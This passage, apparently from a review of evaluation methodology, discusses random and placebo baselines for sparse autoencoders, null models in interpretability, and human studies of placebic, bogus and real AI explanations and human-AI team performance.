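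They trained all of these on activations from the middle of Google's Gemma-2-2B and scored them on standard tests. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it does so. The causal-editing test swaps feature values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". It then checks that the model places Paris in Japan but still thinks that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. For BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, the results were:

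| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. This comparison is generous to the baselines, because the table shows that the 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one, and neither does as well on the other test. The paper's significance tests, which cover two kinds of SAE and three model layers with three training runs each, mostly favour the trained SAEs. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal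 editing. The gaps in probing and causal editing are often small, but most of them seem to be real.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has a perpendicular component of 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. Every feature in the SAE can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any target direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true feature, but a direction at 0.6 could still be quite useful. When they raised the minimum cosine to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, the causal editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a completely frozen decoder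 it was about 0.55.

The interpretability scores need similar care. Labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and the encoder determines which texts those are. Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 in the detailed results is not very surprising. The frozen encoder baseline is a stricter test because its encoder is random. Scores fell a good deal there, with only about 30 per cent of features above 0.7, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. Some of these features still had convincing labels, such as words for kindness and positive traits.

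In two of the three layers tested, causal editing could hardly have separated good SAEs from bad ones. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts but never changes the intended one. In the later Gemma layer, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE that explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. A tie in these layers is therefore weak evidence about SAEs.

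The probing results do support the researchers' criticism. Each Gemma SAE has 73,728 features, and the test picks the best one for each concept. With that many candidates, almost any concept will have some that track it by luck. An auditor who searches a long list of labels for one that fits a suspicion could also find a match by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, and do not conclude that SAEs fail. That seems right, particularly because the language model in these experiments was trained, so a random direction in its activations can still pick up something the model learned. The baselines show that the usual scores are poor evidence that an SAE's directions are the correct ones.

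Comparisons with random features can also expose weak claims about individual concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studies a small network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The standard analysis found five groups of concepts that appeared in every training run. The paper then compared the effect of altering each concept's feature with that of altering randomly chosen features. Only one group, which describes how an option's strike price relates to the market price, had a larger effect, about 4.5 times that of the random features. Probes could recover some of the other concepts from the SAE, but altering their features affected the forecasts no more than altering random ones.

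Measuring reproducibility also requires a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares SAEs trained from different random starting points. After short training, reconstruction could look finished even though the directions from two runs agreed barely more than random directions would, within 1.5 per cent of the baseline. An auditor who trained a second SAE on the same model might then get a different set of features.

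### Dead salmons and the choice of null model

A null model is a system, such as an untrained network, that lacks the thing a researcher claims to have found. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability claims are statistical claims, so researchers should test them against a suitable null model and report the uncertainty in their results.

Its opening demonstration uses BERT, an older language model, with all its weights random. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and correlated many summary measures of its activations with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five in every 100 tests on pure noise will come out significant. As in the salmon study, the researchers deliberately omitted the standard correction for running many tests, which would remove these findings.

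It would not remove the demonstration's other finding, that a probe could predict sentiment from the random network better than chance. The probe can do this because words such as "terrible" are in the input and leave traces in the activations even when the weights are random. Chance is therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about what BERT has learned.

The paper's alternative is to repeat the whole analysis on B random networks and calculate

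p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a result below 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 random networks, the method changed the reading of three kinds of probe:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing. None of them was significantly better than probes on random copies of the model, although the later layers came closer.
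- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat a simple guess.
- **Locations of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the random copies kept the trained word vectors. A probe on the word vectors alone already explained about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clearly significant.

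In the third case, the probe could get most of its score from the word vectors for place names, before the first layer. The layers do add something, but their contribution supports a much smaller claim than the one a score above zero could suggest, which is that the model builds a map of the world as it reads.

As the difference between these tests suggests, the choice of null model determines what a significant result means. The paper lists several options, each of which preserves something different:

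| Null model | What it preserves | What beating it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the input | The finding depends on training |
| Random layers, trained word vectors | What the model knows about single words | The layers add something to the word vectors |
| One block of layers random | Everything learned elsewhere | The finding depends on that block |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular neurons or axes |
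| Partly trained model | Whatever the model learned early | The finding depends on later training |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the frequency of each label | The method found a real link between the two |

Some null models are uninformative for some methods. An ordinary linear probe, for example, can undo a rotation of the activations, so it scores about the same with or without one. For an audit, the most useful null model may be the same model before the fine-tuning that might have introduced the hidden behaviour. If a tool gives the same alarming output for both versions, the output is probably not about that behaviour.

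Null models deal with only some of the ways in which an explanation can go wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems:

- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for it. More data and ordinary statistics help.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A researcher who allows only straight-line relationships, for example, will describe a curved one poorly however much data there is.
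- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so the evidence cannot choose between them.
- **A mismatch between claim and measurement.** A probe shows that information is present, and the researcher reports that the model uses it. A well-chosen null model exposes many such cases.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of these problems and illustrates it with a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the network still works, which suggests that A is responsible for the output. Switching off A instead would suggest that B is responsible. Both explanations reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly and are equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations cannot decide between them.

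A random network would not help here, because the finding depends on how this network works. The researcher can instead test the explanations by setting the input to 0 and forcing A to 1. The network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that mentions only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that mentions only A, which leaves the correct one, in which both units matter. In a large network, it is hard to know which experiments will distinguish the candidate explanations.

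The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands because it is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. An auditor who uses SAE labels or an NLA's descriptions only as leads can claim the same exemption. But anyone who claims that the tool supplies *better* leads than chance or common sense needs to test that separately, by comparing the tool with a sham tool or a strong-prior baseline.

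## Studies with people: empty explanations and trust

People can trust a tool for reasons unrelated to the content of its output, even when it has passed a randomised control. Social psychologists studied a similar problem in the 1970s in how people respond to everyday requests.

### The copying machine

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, suspected that people often respond to the form of a request and ignore its meaning. They tested this on 120 people at a copier in a New York university library. Just before each person paid, an experimenter asked to go first, using one of three requests:

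- **Bare request:** "May I use the xerox machine?"
- **Empty reason:** the same, plus "because I have to make copies"
- **Real reason:** the same, plus "because I'm in a rush"

The experimenter wanted to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The favour counted as small if the other person had more pages than that, and as big if they had fewer. These are the shares of people who agreed:

| Favour | Bare request | Empty reason | Real reason |
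|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Big | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

For a small favour, the empty reason, that the person had copies to make, worked as well as the real one, even though it is true of anyone using a copier. Langer and colleagues think people agree out of habit when a small request comes with something that sounds like a reason, but pay attention when the favour is big. For a big favour, the empty reason did no better than the request alone.

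These percentages are based on very few people. For small favours, only five more people agreed after hearing the empty reason than after the bare request, and an exact test on the 30 people in those two groups gives a two-sided p of about 0.08. The paper's significant result comes from a test that compares both reasons combined with the bare request, so the real reason contributes to it.

In a blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman pools the small and big favours. Requests with no reason then succeed 37.5 per cent of the time, those with an empty reason 50 per cent, and those with a real reason 62.5 per cent. The 12.5-point gain from an empty reason has a standard error of about 11. These totals do not fit the popular claim that any "because" works as well as a good reason. Even the contrast between small and big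 favours is uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19.

Later studies have not supported the original claim. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), Folkes ran the copier experiment again with different wording. People agreed less often after "because I don't want to wait" than after "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Two further copier studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 result. Gelman reports that Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

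Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2018), in *Simple and rationale-providing SMS reminders to promote accelerometer use*, tested the idea on young people who had agreed to wear a motion sensor. Some of the daily text-message reminders included a reason, such as "Because your participation is precious". According to a summary by the consultancy Irrational Labs, the reason made no reliable difference, and everyone wore the sensor for about 75 hours that week.

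The copier experiment is therefore weak evidence that empty reasons persuade people. Its design is still useful because it separates the effect of hearing any reason from the effect of hearing a good one. Researchers have since used this design to test explanations from software.

### Empty explanations from software

Eiband and colleagues used this design with a mock-up of their diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, and ten saw real ones that described what the app calculated from details such as age and weight.

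Afterwards, 2 of the 10 people without explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 with placebic explanations and all 10 with real ones. In the placebic group, 8 people also felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, as did 6 with real explanations and 2 with none. The placebic group can't have learned this from the explanations, which contained almost nothing about it.

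The app recommended a salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The explanations seem to have affected behaviour as well as opinion, but the placebic text was not entirely empty. It promised that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four people in the placebic group who chose the salad gave the best result as their reason. The group without explanations probably never saw that promise.

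With ten people per group, a study can detect a very large difference, such as 2 against 9, but it can't establish that placebic and real explanations work *equally* well, which is how people often remember this one. Four people in each group chose salad, but the true rates could easily differ by 40 percentage points in either direction. Eiband and colleagues are careful about this and only describe their results.

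A similar experiment with teenagers had a different result. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, asked 37 pupils to use Wiski, a website that recommends maths exercises. The placebic explanation was that Wiski's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. The real one showed the estimated number of attempts the pupil would need and the number their peers had needed. Real explanations led to higher scores than placebic ones or no explanation on a measure of trust that combined several qualities, such as competence, integrity and transparency. Placebic explanations did not differ significantly from no explanation on any measure, and the pupils who saw them gave the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity.

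The result also depended on how the researchers measured trust. When they used a single question to ask the pupils directly whether they trusted the recommendations, even the real explanations made no significant difference.

### Satisfaction without learning

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) set out to show that almost any explanation satisfies users more than none. An AI assistant taught online workers two chess tactics in up to ten practice puzzles. When a worker made a wrong move, the assistant recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation, a second also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The workers then tried up to five puzzles without help.

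The 96 people who answered the final survey were about equally satisfied in all three groups, and the small differences favoured the group without explanations. The main prediction therefore failed, although the paper's abstract presents it as demonstrated. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations were annoying because the rest of the screen blurred briefly whenever one appeared.

The groups did differ in their puzzle scores, which rewarded speed and few moves. During practice, the placebic group scored highest, significantly above the group without explanations. In the test it scored lowest, significantly below the group with useful explanations. The group with useful explanations also scored higher in the test than the group without explanations, but not significantly. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people had not finished, had taken too long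 or had made too many mistakes, so these comparisons could depend on which attempts they excluded.

A larger experiment by the same team gives firmer results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 Americans to choose the age at which hypothetical people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. The placebic group also read sentences such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The useful explanation was that people with a long life ahead should file later, because this raises their monthly payments.

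Participants had no help during the test. Their average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 2.9 after none and 3.1 after placebic ones. The difference between useful and placebic explanations was significant, while the difference between useful explanations and none was just short of significance (p = 0.07). The group with useful explanations also earned significantly higher bonuses, which depended on accuracy, than either of the other groups.

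Yet people were as satisfied with the assistant that gave placebic explanations as with the one that gave useful ones. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, found that the gap was within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.048). A satisfaction survey alone would not have shown which explanations taught people something. As in the chess study, placebic explanations did not please people significantly more than no explanations, although the only rating that all three groups gave was satisfaction with the practice session.

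Other studies are just as mixed. In the earlier work that *Beyond Satisfaction* summarises, Pias and colleagues found that placebic explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier. Liu found that they raised trust when people thought the explanation came from a human, but not when they thought it came from a machine. According to Ooge and colleagues, Nourani and colleagues found that meaningless explanations made people think an image classifier was *less* accurate.

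### Explanations with false or misplaced detail

A placebic explanation has no content that could be wrong. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) studied a riskier kind, called bogus explanations in the paper. These give specific, plausible reasons unrelated to how the AI reached its answer.

Eighty people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last in the contest. They then saw predictions from a supposed AI and could change their answers. There was no AI, and the researchers had arranged for half of the predictions to be wrong. Forty of the participants also saw a reason for each prediction. ChatGPT had written these reasons from a randomly chosen line of each song's lyrics.

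The paper reports that fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, meaning that fewer switched to the AI's answer at least once (7 of 40 with explanations, 10 of 40 without). Chance could easily produce that difference. On average, both groups switched in 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The groups also differed before they saw any AI output. The group that later got explanations answered 70 per cent of the songs correctly, and the other group 63 per cent.

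People who saw bogus explanations nevertheless reported slightly more trust, with a median of −0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. Only 31 people completed that questionnaire, so this is weak evidence too. Their comments are more informative. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery. The researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics, but nobody pointed out the contradiction. Of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible.

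Lukassen and colleagues used explanations written for another case. Their readers were language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1), so the results may not carry over to people. The models received forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and judged how far off each was, choosing from four ranges of error. In every condition they also received the data behind the forecast.

| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
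|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| For this forecast | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| For a different week's forecast | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy are well within chance. Confidence rose significantly with the right explanation (p = 0.002) and almost significantly with the wrong one (p = 0.051), and it did not differ significantly between the two. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. That may be correct, but the data would also fit the right explanation raising confidence somewhat more than the wrong one. The effect is also small, and another of their experiments, which made the same comparison between the right explanation and none, found no significant rise in confidence.

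Lukassen and colleagues found a larger and more worrying effect when they corrupted the data behind the forecasts and had the models judge whether each forecast was reliable. The models caught 30 per cent of the unreliable forecasts without an explanation but only 15 per cent with one. The researchers suggest that the explanations made the corrupted figures sound sensible. However, this experiment did not include misplaced explanations, so any fluent text might have had the same effect.

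### Believing that an AI is helping

People can also respond to a description of a system before seeing any of its output. Kosch and colleagues tested this with their word puzzles, which never adapted to anyone. In the first experiment, they analysed data from 255 people in three groups. They told the first group it would have no assistance. They told the second that the puzzles would get easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers. They told the third that an AI would read their heart rate and emotions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them.

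The second group expected to do better than the group without assistance, and afterwards still rated its performance higher. The more impressive webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. Both the second group and the webcam group were more inclined than the group without assistance to agree that the puzzles had adapted well to them. In the second experiment, 100 people tried the puzzles both with and without the webcam story, and rated their performance higher with it.

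Everyone in the first experiment knew about all three versions and which one they had, so some may have repeated what the researchers had led them to expect. But the same could happen in any study where participants know they are trying the new tool.

Kosch and colleagues use this to distinguish three kinds of study:

| Kind of study | What it compares | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
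| Conventional | A new system with a baseline | The system helped, or people's expectations did |
| Placebo-controlled | A working system with a sham one | The system does something beyond raising expectations |
| Placebo study | A sham system with a baseline | Expectations have an effect of their own |

The Eurovision and word-puzzle experiments are placebo studies, since neither included a system that worked. They can show that a sham affects people, but not whether a real explanation would do more. An experiment with three groups, like the one at the copier, can compare no explanation, a sham explanation and a real one with each other.

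Placebo controls seem to be rare in research on how people use computers. Kosch and colleagues searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which covers more than 50 journals and 170 conferences, for papers about placebos. They found 420 papers, and 27 were left after they removed medical papers and passing mentions. Only four used a placebo control. Another 11 or 12 were placebo studies (the paper's text and table disagree), and the rest only acknowledged that placebo effects might be a problem. Most conventional studies never mention placebos, so the search could not count them, and the share of all studies that use a placebo control must be far lower than 4 in 27.

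Ooge and colleagues write that most research on explainable AI compares a system that gives explanations with one that doesn't, and Shymanski and colleagues write that very few studies in the field use placebic explanations. Neither paper gives a figure. According to the reviews that Shymanski and colleagues cite, many papers on explanation methods include no test with users, and many others rely heavily on ratings of satisfaction, trust and confidence.

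### Which outcomes need a placebo group

A study needs a placebo group if it measures trust, satisfaction, confidence or the feeling of having understood. Empty explanations raised these ratings with the diet app but not with the maths website. Because the effect varies so much between settings, researchers cannot subtract a standard amount for it and have to measure it in their own study.

A group without explanations cannot serve as the comparison for some questions. Shymanski and colleagues could not ask people who had seen no explanations how satisfied they were with the explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which had people judge an AI's answers to science and maths problems, also left out one question for the group that saw only the answers.

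Comparing real explanations only with each other does not show how much trust an empty one would have produced. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians rated whether explanations had increased their trust in a model's predictions, on a five-point scale with zero as neutral. The average was 0.54 for explanations that showed how much each input had contributed, 0.37 for those describing what would have changed the prediction, and 0.30 for those giving a rule. These figures help to rank the three types, but an empty explanation might also have scored 0.3.

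A real explanation may raise trust more than a placebic one simply because people find detail convincing, even if they have understood nothing. The Eurovision explanations, for example, were detailed but false. To rule this out, a study also needs explanations that are equally detailed but wrong, such as ones written for another case. An audit could use a sham tool for the same purpose.

Understanding needs to be tested separately from trust, because people can trust a system equally with two kinds of explanation but learn more from one. *GANterfactual* compared ways of explaining an AI system to people without medical training. Some saw LIME, which highlights the regions of an image that influenced the system's answer. Others saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the system to give a different answer. The two groups trusted the system about equally,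 but the LIME group did significantly worse on a test of their mental model of it.

Ratings can also reflect how well the task went. In the Social Security experiment, people who made larger errors were less satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39) and found the explanations less helpful (r = −0.32). Satisfaction with the assistant was almost unrelated to error (r = −0.07). An auditor who has just found a hidden behaviour might likewise give the tool they were using a good rating, whether or not it helped.

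Some researchers observe whether people follow the AI's advice instead of collecting ratings. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) does this for two kinds of counterfactual explanation. The kind that gave intervals made people rely on the AI significantly more than no explanation did. This effect disappeared when the researchers hid important facts about the case, because people in every group then followed the AI most of the time.

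Relying on an AI helps only when the AI is right, so reliance is not the same as understanding either. A study should therefore count separately how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice, as Spillner and colleagues did. With bogus explanations, their participants switched to the AI's answer in 11 per cent of cases where switching would correct a mistake and in 7 per cent of cases where it would introduce one. Without explanations, the figures were 11 and 9 per cent.

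Placebic explanations can affect performance too, at least while people are using them. During practice, the chess players who saw them did better than the group without explanations, but they lost that advantage as soon as the assistant stopped helping. A study that claims its explanations taught people something should therefore test those people on new cases after removing the explanations.

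## Studies with people: explanations and task performance

Studies that measure people's accuracy instead of their trust can support opposite conclusions about the same explanations, depending on the baseline. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone judged 51 per cent of the reviews correctly, hardly better than guessing. With help from an AI that explained its predictions, they reached 75 per cent. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, so people would have done better by copying its answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists seven earlier studies in which people helped by an AI that explained itself did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

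### The person alone and the AI alone

The same pattern holds across a much larger set of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 1,955 results from 420 papers.

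The table gives the pooled differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations so that researchers can combine studies that use different scales. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Meta-analysis | Person with AI, compared with person alone | Person with AI, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older AI | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
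| 2026, generative AI | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Only 171 of the results in the update come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the two figures in the bottom row describe different sets of studies. Gains over the person alone were also larger in the update's smaller experiments, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

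If the law or common sense requires a person to make the decision, the person alone is the right baseline. If an organisation is free to choose, it should compare the person and model together with whichever does better alone. That baseline is slightly too strict when the two perform about equally, because picking the higher score after seeing both tends to pick one inflated by luck.

Whether people and an AI do better together than either does alone depends largely on which of them is better at the task. The 2024 meta-analysis describes an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 69. On photographs of birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Across all the experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when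 people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between results with and without explanations, whichever baseline it used. It concluded that researchers might give explanations less attention. That goes a little far, because the analysis mostly compares different experiments, which varied widely in tasks, participants and AI systems. A better test gives everyone the same AI and shows the explanation to only some of them.

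### The AI's answer without the explanation

For an explanation, the no-tool baseline is a person who has the AI's answer but not the explanation, because the answer may be all that people need. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw its predictions and people who also saw explanations. The predictions improved people's decisions, but adding the explanations had no significant effect.

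A more recent experiment shows how easily an explanation can get credit for the answer that comes with it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles that involved working out the missing panel of a pattern. People answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation, either a heatmap or text written by a language model.

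| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

A study with only the first and last stages would have shown that an AI with explanations raised accuracy by 12 points. But all of that gain came from the AI's answers, and the explanations increased only people's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues used a harder baseline, in which people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. They tested 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. In most earlier studies the AI had been far better than the people, which left the people little to contribute, so the researchers chose examples on which the two were about equally accurate. On the review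 tasks, they also paid a bonus for scores higher than anyone could get just by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent and the AI alone scored 84. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI scored 88. On books and the LSAT, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but explanations made no significant improvement. Explanations written by a person did no better.

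The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people did better with the explanation even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. A study's overall result can therefore depend on how often its AI is right. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. Overall, the explanation would raise accuracy by 2.6 points if the AI were right 84 per cent of the time, but lower it by 1 point if the AI were right 60 per cent of the time.

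People's opinions of the AI's help did not match their scores. Some people saw explanations written by a person, which also gave the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. In the beer task, 70 per cent of this group called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its answer and confidence. The gaps were larger for books and the LSAT, although accuracy was not reliably higher.

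Studies with language models have mostly repeated these findings. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more accurate on average, apparently because people became less selective about when to follow it. Persuasive explanations also made them slower. The effect on confidence is less consistent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation with no explanation in about 200 people and found no difference in confidence or in how much people said they relied on the AI.

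An AI's answers can mislead people even without an explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment with 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers. On the 46 questions the AI had answered correctly, seeing these answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points over having no help. On the 76 it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5 points, which could be due to chance, and people adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not.

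### Where explanations helped

Cohen and colleagues got a very different result when they moved from visual puzzles to LSAT questions. Eighty people, in four groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right on six of the ten.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
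|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations improved accuracy by 24 points over the answer alone. They helped both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the improvement did not come just from people trusting the AI more. People who saw these explanations were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent. Showing the AI's probabilities did not help, so the AI's confidence is not always a harder baseline to beat than its answer alone, although Bansal and colleagues took it to be.

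A likely reason the results differed between the two tasks is that readers can check an argument about a short text against the text, and may notice where it goes wrong. An argument in words about a visual pattern is harder to check. The explanation of an LSAT answer also solves part of the question. If that is why it helped, people learned something about the question but not necessarily about the model. A good textbook solution might have helped as much, although the expert explanations, which Bansal and colleagues had taken from a study guide, did not help as much.

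The experiment had no group that worked without help. In the pilot for Bansal and colleagues' study, people without help answered 67 per cent of a probably overlapping set of LSAT questions correctly. They were different people, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the experiment's. But the AI's answers alone may have made people less accurate, and part of the 24 points may only have made up for that harm.

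Checking may also explain why heatmaps helped specialists in one study. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave domain experts an AI for real tasks from their work, with or without heatmaps showing what had influenced it. In a manufacturing task, the median error rate with heatmaps was a fifth of the rate without them. The researchers had expected heatmaps to help because experts could check what influenced the AI against their own knowledge. The two groups make a good comparison because both had an AI's help.

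Material that people can check may be more useful than an AI's own account of its answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people verify facts in AI outputs with help from an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) draws the same lesson from this and other work, and adds that the usual aids can make over-reliance worse, especially when a model is confidently wrong.

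The 2026 meta-analysis also looks more favourable to explanations than the 2024 one. Studies in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence for explanations, because the person alone had neither the explanation nor the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many characteristics of the studies without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. They treat the result as a hypothesis to test in new experiments.

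### Predicting what a model will do

People can do a task well with a model's help without understanding the model. Researchers can test understanding more directly by asking people to predict the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

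Such a test is easy to spoil, because an explanation can contain the answer. LIME, for example, shows the predicted probability as well as the most influential words or facts. Someone who has this for a test case can simply read off what the model predicted. Hase and Bansal prevented this in two ways:

- **Forward test.** People studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations, and made the predictions again. They never saw an explanation of a test case.
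- **Counterfactual test.** People saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version. In the second round they also had an explanation, but only of the original prediction.

The researchers included equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so people could not succeed by working out the true answer and assuming the model would agree. People also had to predict every case, because otherwise a method that applied to only a few easy cases could have looked excellent.

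Thirty-two students with some training in computing or statistics gave about 2,100 responses. Besides LIME, the study tested rules that nearly guarantee a prediction, similar examples (called prototypes), small edits that would change the prediction, and a combination of all four methods. LIME improved predictions about incomes by 11 points, give or take about 9. Prototypes improved predictions in the counterfactual test by 10 points, with a similar margin. The other 18 estimates in the paper's main results ranged from −3 to +7 points, and none was significant. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 estimates, so two are weak evidence.

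One counterfactual case shows how an explanation can help. The model judged the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny moment". LIME showed that the model's verdict rested mainly on "funny" and "moment", which suggested that the verdict would stay the same. Three of six responses were right before the explanations, and five of six were right after people saw the LIME output or a prototype.

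Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in the second round to the explanations. In the forward test, however, people also saw the examples a second time, which could have helped by itself. Hase and Bansal could have measured this effect by having another group go through both rounds without explanations.

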